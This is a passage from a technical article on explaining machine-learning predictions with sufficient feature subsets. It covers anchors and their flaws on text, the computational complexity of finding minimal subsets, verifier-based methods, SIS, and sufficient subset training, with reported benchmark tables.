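For a short sentence this does no harm, because the beam has room for every word. Suppose, however, that the review has 100 different words and that the search fills its ten places at random from the tied candidates. The chance that at least one of the two relevant words survives the first round is

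$$1-\frac{\binom{98}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}}=1-\frac{90\cdot 89}{100\cdot 99}\approx 0.19.$$

If one word of the pair survives, the next round adds its partner and finds the pair. If neither survives, they have another chance of about 19% in the second round, but any anchor found that way contains a needless word. This calculation is idealised, since real models are rarely so symmetrical, and even a modest effect of "bad" on its own would make the search more likely to keep it.

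A milder version of the problem affects simple AND models. If a model requires four words, each word alone raises the precision only from 1/16 to 1/8. That gap is smaller than the tolerance of 0.1, so KL-LUCB may stop before separating the relevant words from the rest. The search is thus least reliable for predictions that depend on many features jointly, which importance scores also describe worst.

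A search in the opposite direction, starting from the full text, would handle the "both or neither" model easily. Freeing "not" or "bad" would cut the precision to 1/2, while freeing any of the other 98 words would leave it unchanged. But Arenas and colleagues used a decision tree to show that such a search has its own difficulties under probabilistic sufficiency.

### Results with simulated users

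Ribeiro and colleagues first tested anchors with simulated users, before a study with 26 students. They used three tables of data, on income, on repeat arrests and on loans, and trained three models on each. The simulated user sees one explanation and then predicts the model's output for unseen people. With an anchor, the user makes a prediction only if the rule applies. With LIME, one kind of user applies the scores to everybody. Another kind predicts only if the linear explanation gives a probability above a certain threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues tuned so that the precision matched that of anchors. All figures are percentages of real test cases:

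| Data and model | Precision, anchor | Precision, LIME applied to all | Coverage, anchor | Coverage, LIME with tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Arrests, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Arrests, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
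| Arrests, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The precision of anchors ranges from 93.4% to 99.7%. Two values are below 95%, which is possible because the method's guarantee applies to perturbed inputs, not real ones. But a typical anchor applies to only 1.1% to 28.6% of the people in the test set.

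The comparison with the first LIME user is somewhat unfair, because anchor users can abstain and this LIME user never does. When both can abstain, LIME has the higher coverage in five of the nine cases and anchors in four. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no real user could tune the threshold this way, because that requires looking at the test data, and the right value varied between 67% and 91%. So the experiment supports only the limited claim that an anchor includes the conditions for using it, which a list of scores lacks. It does not show that one anchor explains more of the model.

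Ribeiro and colleagues also used a greedy procedure to pick a set of anchors that together cover as many validation cases as possible. For the boosted trees that predict repeat arrests, ten anchors chosen this way covered about half the test cases, while a single anchor covered 4.8% on average.

### Long, empty and conflicting rules

One limit Ribeiro and colleagues discuss is that anchors become long when the instance is close to the model's decision boundary. In their example, the income model predicts with a probability of only 0.57 that a man earns more than $50,000. Almost any change to his data flips the prediction, so his anchor needs nine of the twelve available conditions: his country, capital losses, race, relationship, marital status, age range, sex, education and occupation. Such a rule will fit hardly anyone else, and the reader learns little from it except that the decision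 was close. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be preferable in such cases.

At the other extreme, the anchor can be empty. Alibi's *Anchors*, the documentation of a software library that includes the method, explains that this happens when perturbing the input almost never changes the label, which is typical of very imbalanced data. If a bank's model refuses 97% of perturbed applications, the empty rule is a valid but uninformative anchor for every refusal.

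Sometimes no rule reaches the threshold. The 2018 paper states that the search must eventually succeed, because a rule that matches the instance exactly is always valid. But the library sorts numerical values into ranges, and even the longest rule lets them vary within those ranges. If the model's decision boundary runs through a range, the precision can stay below 0.95 whatever conditions the search adds. Alibi then returns the best rule that failed the test, so users should check the reported precision.

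Two anchors can also conflict, meaning that they predict different labels for an input that satisfies both. This is impossible with robust sufficiency, because the model gives each input only one label. With a precision of 0.95, each rule may have exceptions, and every input in the overlap is an exception to at least one of the two rules. If both precisions hold for the same distribution, the overlap therefore can't exceed 5% of the sum of their coverages. This limit doesn't apply to text and images, because each instance has its own perturbation distribution.

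Ribeiro and colleagues considered conflicts unlikely and suggested alerting the user and perhaps raising the threshold if one occurs. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, tested for conflicts with a logic solver. The solver looks for an input that satisfies two rules with different predictions. The input must be consistent, so it can't, for example, have two values for the same feature. They conclude that the anchor method does not prevent conflicts. Their test shows that a conflicting input is possible, but not how often users would encounter one.

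The last of these limits is that perturbed inputs can be unrealistic. A perturbed table row may combine "husband" from the instance with "female" from another row. In one image test, the anchor for "beagle" consisted of parts of the dog, and the network remained over 90% confident when these parts appeared under water, in the sky or on a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as evidence that the network doesn't need the features that people would consider essential. But these images are far out-of-distribution, so they are weak evidence about ordinary photos.

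### Anchors for text and repeated words

The official software for text differs from the 2018 paper in ways that affect the explanations. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) found in *A Sea of Words* that by default it replaces words with the placeholder "UNK" instead of similar words. They proved that the procedure is equivalent to flipping an independent coin for each word outside the rule to decide whether to replace it, as in the toy model. The software also minimises the rule's length instead of maximising its coverage.

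To prove more, they made three simplifications. They assumed an exhaustive search, which considers every possible rule and picks the shortest valid one, or the most precise of these if there are several. They assumed that the placeholder has no effect on the model, so that replacing a word is the same as deleting it. And they studied models that ignore word order because they use TF-IDF, a representation that multiplies each word's count in the text by a weight that is higher for rarer words.

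One of their results is that repeating a word can remove it from the explanation. Take a model that is positive only if a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is {"very", "good"}, as it should be. Now suppose the review contains "very" $m$ times. If the rule fixes only "good", the prediction changes only if all $m$ copies of "very" disappear, so

$$\mathrm{prec}(\{\text{"good"}\})=1-2^{-m}.$$

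With four copies of "very", this is 0.9375, just below the threshold. With five it is 0.969, so {"good"} becomes a valid anchor and replaces the pair because it is shorter. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this with the official software, where "very" usually disappeared from the anchor once it occurred five times. The model's prediction still depends on both words, and "very" looks unnecessary only because the perturbations so rarely delete every copy.

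They also proved that the exhaustive search finds the shorter of two explanations. For example, a model might classify a review as positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". If a review contains all three words, the anchor is {"good"}. The user doesn't see the pair {"not", "bad"}, just as minimum subsets left out {income, debts} in the guarantor example.

With a good approximation of the precision, the search on a linear model ranks the words by coefficient times rarity weight and adds them from the top until the rule reaches the threshold. Words that count against the prediction are never added. This is reassuring, but it also means an anchor with several words, like the earlier two-feature subset, can come from a score without interactions.

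In experiments with linear models, the official software followed this ranking only in part. Lopardo and colleagues compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words and divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. This overlap averaged 0.69 on short restaurant reviews but only 0.35 and 0.32 on longer reviews from Yelp and IMDB. When they included only predictions with a confidence below 0.75, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. Overlap is lower for confident predictions because they have many short anchors, and the software picks one of them more or less at random.

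The results for neural networks were similar. Lopardo and colleagues replaced the coefficients with the model's gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's value. The average overlap over all positive predictions was between 0.45 and 0.76, and it was mostly higher for less confident predictions. They suggest that users with access to the gradient could get much the same words from it without sampling. If that holds, these anchors contain little information about interactions, because a ranking by gradient is based on each word separately.

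The exhaustive search never includes a word that the model ignores, but the official software can. In one test, "indie" had a coefficient of zero, yet it appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors over 100 runs on the same review. Lopardo and colleagues suspect that the approximate search is the cause. A sampled estimate can easily rank a useless word above a useful one, and no later step removes a word once it is in a rule.

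### How anchors and LIME differ on simple models

*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) tests LIME and anchors on models simple enough for the right answer to be known. For a model that needs both "very" and "good", LIME gives the two words the same score however often they occur, because it deletes all copies of a word together when it perturbs a text. For a model that accepts either "good" or the pair "not" and "bad", LIME gives all three words positive scores, with the highest for "good", while anchors contain only "good". LIME therefore shows more of the words that the model uses, but not how they combine.

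Lopardo and Garreau also tested a model that is positive if the review contains "not" and "bad", or "very" and "good". If each word occurs once, both pairs are valid anchors of the same length, so the choice between them is arbitrary. When they repeated "very", the anchors changed. If the rule fixes only "good", the prediction stays positive if at least one "very" remains, or if both "not" and "bad" do. With three copies of "very" the precision is $7/8+1/8\cdot1/4\approx0.906$, and with four it is $15/16+1/16\cdot1/4\approx0.953$. From four copies on, {"good"} is enough by itself, and the anchor contains neither of the pairs the model uses.

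For a broader comparison, they trained linear models on the restaurant, Yelp and IMDB reviews and measured how well each method found the words that contributed most to a prediction. Anchors had an average overlap of 0.67, 0.29 and 0.22 with the true top words, and LIME did better. The test favours LIME by design because it measures how well a method ranks words, which anchors are not meant to do.

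### Stability and newer variants

Since a prediction often has several valid anchors, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) treats each anchor as one of a set of admissible explanations. This makes the method unstable in practice, because two runs on the same text can return different words that are both right. Longer texts make the instability worse. When Lopardo and colleagues compared the official software with their exhaustive version, the average overlap was at least 0.87 on restaurant reviews for every model they tried, but as low as 0.68 on Yelp reviews. Their main finding held under more realistic perturbations. When a language model chose the replacement words, the anchors of a small neural network still matched the gradient ranking well, with an overlap of 0.83, although the method was ten times slower and the anchors were longer.

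Despite these problems, the method is still widely used as a point of comparison, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Recent variants mostly try to make it faster. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) stores unfinished rules from earlier explanations, with a precision of about 0.8, and reuses them for similar inputs. If a stored rule is {"best"} and the new review contains "nice" instead, MAnchors replaces "best" with "nice" and then adds conditions until the precision reaches 0.95. For a sentiment classifier based on the language model Llama 3 8B, this cut the average time per explanation from 513 to 59 seconds. For the other models in the main tests, MAnchors was about twice as fast.

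The faster method lengthened the average rule for the Llama model from 4.3 to 5.4 words and lowered coverage from 0.10 to 0.09, while precision stayed nearly the same. In another test with the smaller model Gemma 2 2B, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues also report a $\delta$ of 0.6, much looser than the 0.05 of the 2018 paper, so the times may not hold at the stricter setting. Because the starting rule comes from memory, the anchor for a text can depend on which texts the user explained before it.

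*ReasonX* (2026) confirms on 100 test cases that raising the precision threshold makes anchors longer and lowers their coverage. Its own method, which takes rules from decision trees, achieved higher precision and coverage than anchors. But its rules were longer on average, and it sometimes returned no rule, whereas the anchor method always returns one. Averaging over only the cases with a rule may leave out the harder predictions, so the two sets of figures are not fully comparable.

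## The cost of finding and checking a small sufficient subset

A method that explains predictions with sufficient subsets must check whether a given subset is sufficient and search for a small one among the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features. Checking baseline sufficiency takes one run of the model, so almost all the computation goes into the search. Checking robust sufficiency can take an enormous amount of computation even for a single subset. If 20 yes-or-no features are free to vary, the label has to stay the same for all 1,048,576 combinations of their values.

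### How the cost depends on the model

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the computing time grows with the size of the input. A problem is *polynomial* if the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, which usually means the problem is manageable. A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, as a completed sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution. It is in *coNP* if every "no" answer has such evidence. Checking robust sufficiency is in coNP for ordinary models, because one input that changes the label proves that the subset is not sufficient. A problem is in $\Sigma_2^P$ (read "Sigma-2-P") if every "yes" answer has evidence, but checking that evidence is itself a coNP problem. The question "is there a sufficient subset of at most five features?" is in this class, because the evidence is a proposed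 subset, which must still be checked for sufficiency. The *complete* problems of a class are its hardest, and most experts believe that no polynomial algorithm exists for the complete problems of these three classes.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how computationally hard it is to find and check a small sufficient subset for perceptrons, decision trees and neural networks with ReLU units, using yes-or-no features and robust sufficiency. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last row of the table is not in their paper but follows from their results on counting.

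| Task | Perceptron | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one subset | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimum subset | polynomial | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Find the fewest changes that flip the label | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Count the inputs that share some fixed values and get label 1 | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |
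| Compute exact Shapley values for the label (fair coin flips) | #P-hard | polynomial | #P-hard |

The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem instead of deciding whether one exists. Experts believe its complete problems are even harder than those of $\Sigma_2^P$.

A minimum sufficient subset is easy to find for a perceptron because its score contains no interactions. Freeing a feature can lower the score by at most a fixed amount, whatever the other features do. An algorithm can therefore rank the features by this amount and keep them in order, largest first, until the rest can no longer change the label. The same method works for other additive scores, such as those of neural additive models, which run a small network on each feature and add the outputs. In a decision tree, the effect of freeing one feature depends on which others are free, so no single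 ranking is enough. Flat explanations and minimum subsets are both easy to compute for an additive score, but the search for a minimum subset takes much more computation in the models where a subset could give more information than a ranking.

### Exact Shapley values for the same models

Shapley values can be just as hard to compute. Suppose the replacement values come from fair coin flips and the model's output is its label. By the efficiency condition, the scores sum to the label of the instance minus the average label over all $2^n$ inputs, so anyone with the exact scores could calculate how many inputs the model labels 1. Barceló and colleagues proved that this count is #P-complete for perceptrons and neural networks, so the exact scores are at least as hard to compute.

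An algorithm can compute Shapley values for a decision tree in polynomial time. The tree's label is a sum over the leaves marked 1, and each leaf only requires certain values for the features on its path. For each leaf, the features whose values in the instance meet its conditions are interchangeable with one another, and so are the features whose values don't. The algorithm can therefore count subsets by size instead of listing them.

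Neither form of explanation is always easier to compute. For a decision tree, exact Shapley values are easy and a minimum sufficient subset is hard, while the reverse is true for a perceptron's label. If the output is the perceptron's raw score, Shapley values are easy too, since each is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and one half. For neural networks, both are intractable in the worst case, and practical methods approximate them.

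Sampling makes one of these approximations practical. With 738 random inputs, a method can estimate the precision of a single subset to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however many features the model has. This is why anchors can run on large models even though computing their precision exactly would be infeasible. But sampling doesn't reduce the number of subsets to search.

### Weaker requirements and approximate answers

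Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that the search remains hard even under a weaker kind of sufficiency. For neural networks with ReLU units, finding a minimum baseline-sufficient subset is NP-complete, although each check takes only one run of the network. The robust version is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, including for continuous inputs. The probabilistic version is hard for the class NP$^{\mathrm{PP}}$, where even checking a proposed solution means deciding whether a probability is large enough.

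Finding a subset that is nearly as small as possible is also hard. For robust sufficiency with $n$ features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a subset within a factor of about $\sqrt n$ of the minimum size, unless the hardest problems in $\Sigma_2^P$ can be solved in polynomial time. For 10,000 features this factor is 100, so an algorithm might return 500 features when five would be enough. For baseline and probabilistic sufficiency the factor is close to $n$, which is hardly better than returning every feature.

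Decision trees have the same problem with probabilistic subsets, despite their reputation for being easy to interpret. In *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, Kozachinskiy (2023) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell two extreme situations apart, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm). For example, with 10,000 features and a suitable choice of his parameter, one tree has a set of ten features that keeps the label with a probability of at least 75%, while in the other tree every set of fewer than 9,990 features keeps it with a probability below 25%.

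These theorems concern the worst case as the number of features grows, so a fast answer may still be possible for a particular bank's model with 12 columns. But they imply that a fast general method has to give up something, usually the guarantee that its subset is the smallest.

### When minimal subsets are easy

A minimal subset is often a reasonable substitute for a minimum one. For robust sufficiency in a decision tree, dropping features one at a time quickly finds a minimal subset. Each check takes time proportional to the size of the tree, because it only tests whether the fixed values leave a path to a leaf with another label.

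One-at-a-time deletion doesn't reliably find a minimal subset when sufficiency is probabilistic. Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds minimal probabilistically sufficient subsets for all decision trees. The difficulty is that deletion can stop too early, as it does in their example with the probability 5/8.

They also found two exceptions. One is a *monotone* tree, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the prediction from 1 to 0, so one-at-a-time deletion works again. The other is a tree in which each branch shares only a few features with the rest, so an algorithm can solve the branches almost separately. For other trees, they translate the problem into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Such solvers are often fast in practice despite the bad worst case. But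 with $n$ features, the formula for probabilistic subsets can be about $n^2$ times as long as the tree, while the formula for robust subsets grows only in proportion to the tree's size.

In their unifying paper, Bassan, Huang and Katz explain such differences by how the probability of keeping the label changes as more features are fixed. Deletion works if fixing another feature never lowers this probability. That always holds when the probability is averaged over all inputs, but it can fail for a single prediction. When the average is over a dataset, finding a minimal subset takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks.

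Finding a minimum subset also depends on how a feature's contribution changes as the subset grows. With independent features, the average probability of keeping the label is *supermodular*: fixing a feature helps at least as much when more of the others are already fixed. The average probability that changing a subset changes the label is *submodular*, so each additional feature helps less and less. Submodular problems suit a greedy search, which adds whichever feature helps most at each step. Bassan, Huang and Katz used submodularity to guarantee a contrastive subset whose size exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. The guarantee for sufficient subsets is weaker and also depends on how much a feature's effect varies with the others. For single predictions, they proved that no comparable guarantee is possible, even if the dataset contains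 just one example.

### Deleting features with a verifier

For a neural network, one-at-a-time deletion needs a *verifier*, a program that either proves no allowed input changes the label or finds one that does. An input is usually allowed if each free feature is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of its actual value. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the basic loop, in which the verifier tests whether the current subset is still sufficient without feature $i$. If it is, the method drops the feature.

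The order in which the loop tries features can change the answer. In the example of the bank and the guarantor, if the loop tries the guarantor first, it can free it, because income and debts are still fixed and are enough for the loan. The result is {income, debts}. If the loop starts with income and then tries debts, it can free both, and the result is {guarantor}. A good order tries unimportant features first, so methods often use importance scores to choose it. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that this is somewhat circular, because the explanation was supposed to reveal importance.

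Testing each feature separately and then freeing all those that pass would save time, but it is unsound. With OR at (1,1), either feature can vary alone without changing the label, but if both vary, the label can flip. Boumazouza and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating an upper limit on how far each feature could push the score towards another class. Their method then frees a group of features if their combined limits are too small to change the label. Because the limits can overestimate but not underestimate the features' effects, the resulting subset is guaranteed to be sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

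A verifier can also run out of time. Internally, it calculates how close the network's score could come to changing the label. If the estimate is too rough, the verifier divides the problem in two, according to whether a particular ReLU unit is on or off, and tries again. The number of cases can double with each division. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, show the consequences with a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine features:

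1. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 can vary together, so the method frees them.
2. It finds an input that changes the label when feature 6 varies as well, so feature 6 stays fixed.
3. It runs out of time on feature 7, which the usual method also fixes, to be safe.
4. It proves that feature 8 can vary too, but runs out of time on feature 9.

The explanation {6, 7, 9} is sufficient, but only feature 6 has a counterexample that justifies including it. De Palma and colleagues therefore propose marking features such as 7 as "unknown" and letting them vary in later tests. The larger range of inputs makes counterexamples easier to find, and in the example the verifier now finds them for features 8 and 9. The new explanation, {6, 7, 8, 9}, is larger, but the user can see which features have counterexamples and which one the verifier could not settle. However, a counterexample found while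 feature 7 varies does not prove that feature 8 is necessary when feature 7 is fixed, and the first run showed that it isn't.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Until recently, exact methods were mostly limited to networks with a few dozen ReLU units. The largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested has seven layers, about 230,000 units and 17.2 million parameters. They also tested a three-layer network with about 24,600 units. The images are handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photos (CIFAR-10). The table gives the average size of the explanations and the average time per image:

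| Network and images | Size, usual method | Time | Size, with "unknowns" | Features with a counterexample | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, digits | 248 | 45 min | 255 | 160 | 10 min |
| 3 layers, photos | 461 | 2.5 h | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
| 7 layers, digits | 452 | 4.0 h | 457 | 207 | 74 min |
| 7 layers, photos | 731 | 7.1 h | 733 | 467 | 109 min |

The usual method found no counterexamples on these networks, so after up to seven hours it had not shown that any feature in the explanation was needed. The averages cover only ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one. Both networks were also trained to resist small changes to the input, which makes proofs easier, and ordinary networks of the same size may be harder to prove things about.

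Boumazouza and colleagues compared their method with VeriX+, the leading earlier method, on digits and traffic signs. A final run of VeriX+ removed any features their method had kept unnecessarily. For a convolutional network on digits, the average explanation shrank from 160 to 114 pixels and the time fell from 57 to 34 seconds. For a fully connected network on traffic signs, the time fell from 56 to 9 seconds, but the explanation grew from 313 to 333 features, so the paper's claim of consistently smaller explanations doesn't hold for every network. They also explained predictions of a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, on CIFAR-10, and believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture.

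Besides being slow to find, a sufficient subset can be too large for most readers to learn much from. The 452 pixels for the seven-layer network cover more than half of a 784-pixel digit image. The guarantee is also narrower than the word "sufficient" suggests, because it only covers changes of up to a quarter of the full brightness range in each free pixel. Sampling gives weaker guarantees but works on much larger models. The anchor tests, for example, included Llama 3 8B, a language model with more than 400 times as many parameters as the seven-layer network.

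### Greedy search without a solver

Carter and colleagues (2019) introduced *sufficient input subsets* (SIS), a method that only needs to run the model. It masks one feature at a time, always choosing the one whose masking leaves the model's score highest, until every feature is masked. It then restores the features in reverse order until the score reaches a chosen threshold. The restored features form the first subset. SIS then masks them permanently and repeats the procedure on the remaining features, so the subsets never overlap.

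For example, the film review with "nice" and "very good" has a score of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, SIS first masks the words that the model ignores, because masking them doesn't change the score. It then masks "nice", which leaves the score at 0.9. Masking "very" next lowers the score to 0.6, whereas masking "good" would lower it to 0, so SIS masks "very" before "good". It then adds the words back in reverse order. "Good" alone brings the score to 0.6, and adding "very" brings it to 0.9, so the subset is {"very", "good"}. With a threshold of 0.6, SIS would return {"good"} and then {"nice"}.

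The first pass takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ runs of the model, which is 5,050 for 100 words and 307,720 for the 784 pixels of a digit. That is far fewer than $2^n$ but still a lot for a slow model. According to Bassan, Eliav and Gur, SIS and anchors often have to treat groups of features as single units or, for SIS, concentrate on predictions the model makes with a large margin. SIS also doesn't guarantee a minimum subset. Its result may not even be minimal, because it uses baseline sufficiency, where adding a feature to a sufficient subset can make it insufficient.

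### Checking anchors with exact reasoning

A solver can also test rules that another method found by sampling. It looks for any input that satisfies the rule's conditions but gets a different label. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this for boosted trees and found that, on most of their datasets, the great majority of explanations from anchors and other heuristic methods failed the test.

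Anchors are only meant to be probabilistically sufficient, so these failures are less damning than they sound. If a rule leaves 20 yes-or-no features free and all combinations are equally likely, it can have 52,428 counterexamples and still have a precision of 95%. The robust test rejects it after finding one. A solver would also refute the anchor {"good"} for the review with five copies of "very" by deleting all five. The precision figure and the rejection can both be correct. The failures matter to a reader who takes the rule as a statement about every input that meets its conditions, and a safety-critical system may need the rule to hold that strictly.

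Testing the guarantee that anchors do provide requires counting the exceptions to a rule rather than looking for one. Exact counting is #P-complete for a neural network, so a practical test must use approximate counting or fresh samples. It must also use the original method's perturbation distribution, because a rule can hold for 96% of the inputs from that distribution but for a far smaller share when all possible inputs are weighted equally.

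### When the model misreads masked inputs

All these checks assume that the model's output on an altered input reveals something about the original prediction. This is doubtful when the altered input is out-of-distribution. Suppose a sentiment model labels text as positive when most of it is masked. For a positive review, the subset {"the"} then passes the test, although "the" had no effect on the original prediction. Masking can also change the label even when the masked words were irrelevant, so the search keeps unnecessary words.

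Bassan, Eliav and Gur warn that searching for the smallest subset can make the problem worse. A search tries many masked inputs and keeps the ones that pass, including those that pass by accident. If each inadequate subset had a 2% chance of keeping the label by accident, independently of the others, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 100 such subsets would pass. Smaller subsets also leave more of the input masked, so the test resembles normal use less. Hase and colleagues (2021) drew attention to this problem in language models, where it often leads to counterintuitive subsets, according to Bassan, Eliav and Gur.

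A formal proof of robust sufficiency must cover every input in the permitted range, including impossible ones, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. If the model gives this applicant a different label, the method must fix more features to rule the case out, which makes the explanation longer.

Checking only realistic inputs is a remedy, but it can make the check harder. If logical rules define which inputs are realistic, even finding one that obeys them can be hard. Suppose a decision tree asks only whether feature $t$ is 1, and the instance being explained has $t=1$. Let an input count as realistic if $t=1$ or if some formula $F$ over the other features is true. The empty subset is then sufficient exactly when no values make $F$ true, and deciding that is coNP-complete. Without the rules, the check only requires reading the tree's single question.

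Using only real examples from a dataset avoids such rules, but too few examples match once many features are fixed. If yes-or-no features are independent and evenly split, only about ten rows in 10,000 share any ten given values. Confirming a precision of 95% takes 59 samples, even if every one of them keeps the label. With 20 fixed values, usually only the instance itself matches, so almost any subset of that size passes. A generative model can produce more examples, but it slows the method down, as it did for anchors, and its errors affect the explanation.

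Another approach is to change the model instead of the test. Hase and colleagues, among others, included randomly masked texts in language models' training so that such inputs would be familiar. Bassan, Eliav and Gur object that random masking doesn't settle which words to hide or how many. If the masking hides the words that determine the right answer, the model may become less accurate.

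## Models trained to name their own sufficient subset

Developers can train a model to output a sufficient subset with each prediction, instead of searching for one after training. The user then gets the explanation almost instantly. Training also includes masked inputs, so they are less unfamiliar to the model.

### From selected words to selected features

The idea comes from text classification. In 2016, Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola trained two networks together. The first picks some words of a review, and the second predicts the rating from them. Penalties keep the selection short and favour neighbouring words. This design, called *select-then-predict*, is attractive because the second network receives only the selected words.

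L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019) apply the same design to features of any kind. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, describe each as a *selector* and a *predictor* that learn jointly. Write $s(x)$ for the subset that the selector picks, $m(x,s(x))$ for the input with everything else masked, and $q$ for the probability that the predictor gives to the label $y$. INVASE maximises the average of

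$$\log q\bigl(y \mid m(x,s(x))\bigr) - \lambda\,|s(x)|,$$

which rewards correct predictions and penalises large subsets. L2X limits the number of features instead of using a penalty. The selector learns once from the whole dataset and then needs a single run per instance, whereas anchors need a new search each time.

The self-explaining neural networks that David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola introduced in 2018 also produce an explanation with the prediction, but it is a list of weights. As Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe the design, the network first turns the raw input into a few higher-level features $c_i$, often called concepts, and then predicts

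$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,c_i + \alpha_0.$$

The weights $\alpha_i(x)$ can differ from one input to the next, and training keeps them close to the gradient of the output.

Concepts may mean more to a reader than pixels do, but a list of concept weights still doesn't show how the concepts combine. At (1,1), weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit both the product $c_1c_2$ and the average of the two concepts, just as AND and the average had the same Shapley values. The product's gradient at this point is 1 for each concept, but weights of 1 and 1 would sum to 2 when the product is 1, so the weights can't match the gradient exactly here.

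### How sufficient subset training works

Bassan, Eliav and Gur call their method *sufficient subset training* (SST). It uses one network with two outputs, and each training step runs the network twice:

1. The network reads the complete input $x$. It outputs class probabilities $h_1(x)$ and, for every feature, a number between 0 and 1, together written $h_2(x)$.
2. The features whose number reaches a threshold, normally 0.5, form the subset $S$.
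3. The method builds a masked input $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$, which keeps the features in $S$ and replaces the others.
4. The network reads the masked input, and the loss compares the result with the label from the first run.

The loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. $L_{\text{faith}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network, given the masked input, assigns to the label it chose for the complete input. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. $L_{\text{card}}$ is the sum of the numbers in $h_2(x)$, so it pushes towards small subsets. The network could select every feature without this term, and would select none if the term had too much weight. Bassan, Eliav and Gur set $\lambda$ to 1 and tried a range of values for $\xi$.

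The replacement values depend on the kind of sufficiency. For baseline sufficiency, they are zeros in images and the mask token in text. For probabilistic sufficiency, the method draws them at random. For robust sufficiency, it uses an *adversarial attack*, which follows the gradient to find the changes most likely to flip the label. In the main image tests, the attack could change each pixel's value outside $S$ by at most 0.12 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the attack finds no counterexample, one may still exist, so this guarantee is weaker than a verifier's.

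A select-then-predict model uses only the selected features to make its prediction, whereas a network trained with SST uses the complete input, so features outside $S$ may well have influenced its prediction. The training only encourages the network to give the same label without them.

### Results on images

Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained a small network on MNIST digits, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photos. They compared SST with anchors, SIS and gradient search, which uses gradients to find important image regions. The table gives the average size of the subsets as a percentage of the input. Faithfulness is the percentage of test images whose label did not change under the attack.

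| Method | MNIST, size | MNIST, faithfulness | CIFAR-10, size | CIFAR-10, faithfulness | ImageNet, size | ImageNet, faithfulness | ImageNet, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98 | 97.5 | 20.88 | 86.5 | 20.29 | 88.9 | 119 |
| SIS | 2.35 | 98.1 | 0.87 | 84.6 | 0.15 | 77.3 | 262 |
| Gradient search | 40.36 | 97.6 | 60.70 | 92.4 | 78.97 | 90.9 | 267 |
| SST | 1.42 | 99.3 | 12.99 | 90.4 | 0.46 | 80.9 | about 0.0001 |

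SST is by far the fastest method, but its subsets are both the smallest and the most faithful only on MNIST. On ImageNet, its subsets are much smaller than anchors but fail more often. SST also lowered prediction accuracy by 4.7% on ImageNet and 1.96% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy rose by 0.15% on MNIST.

Training takes longer too, because each step needs two passes and the attack adds more. On ImageNet, it took about 80 hours instead of 21. Computing an anchor takes 119 seconds, so the extra training time would be recovered after about 1,800 explanations.

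The rival methods explained ordinary networks, while SST explained a network trained to keep its label when the features outside the subset it selects change. So the table can't show which method explains a given network better. That would require running anchors and SIS on the SST network as well. SST also can't explain a model that a bank already uses. The bank would have to retrain it, and the explanations would then be about the new model.

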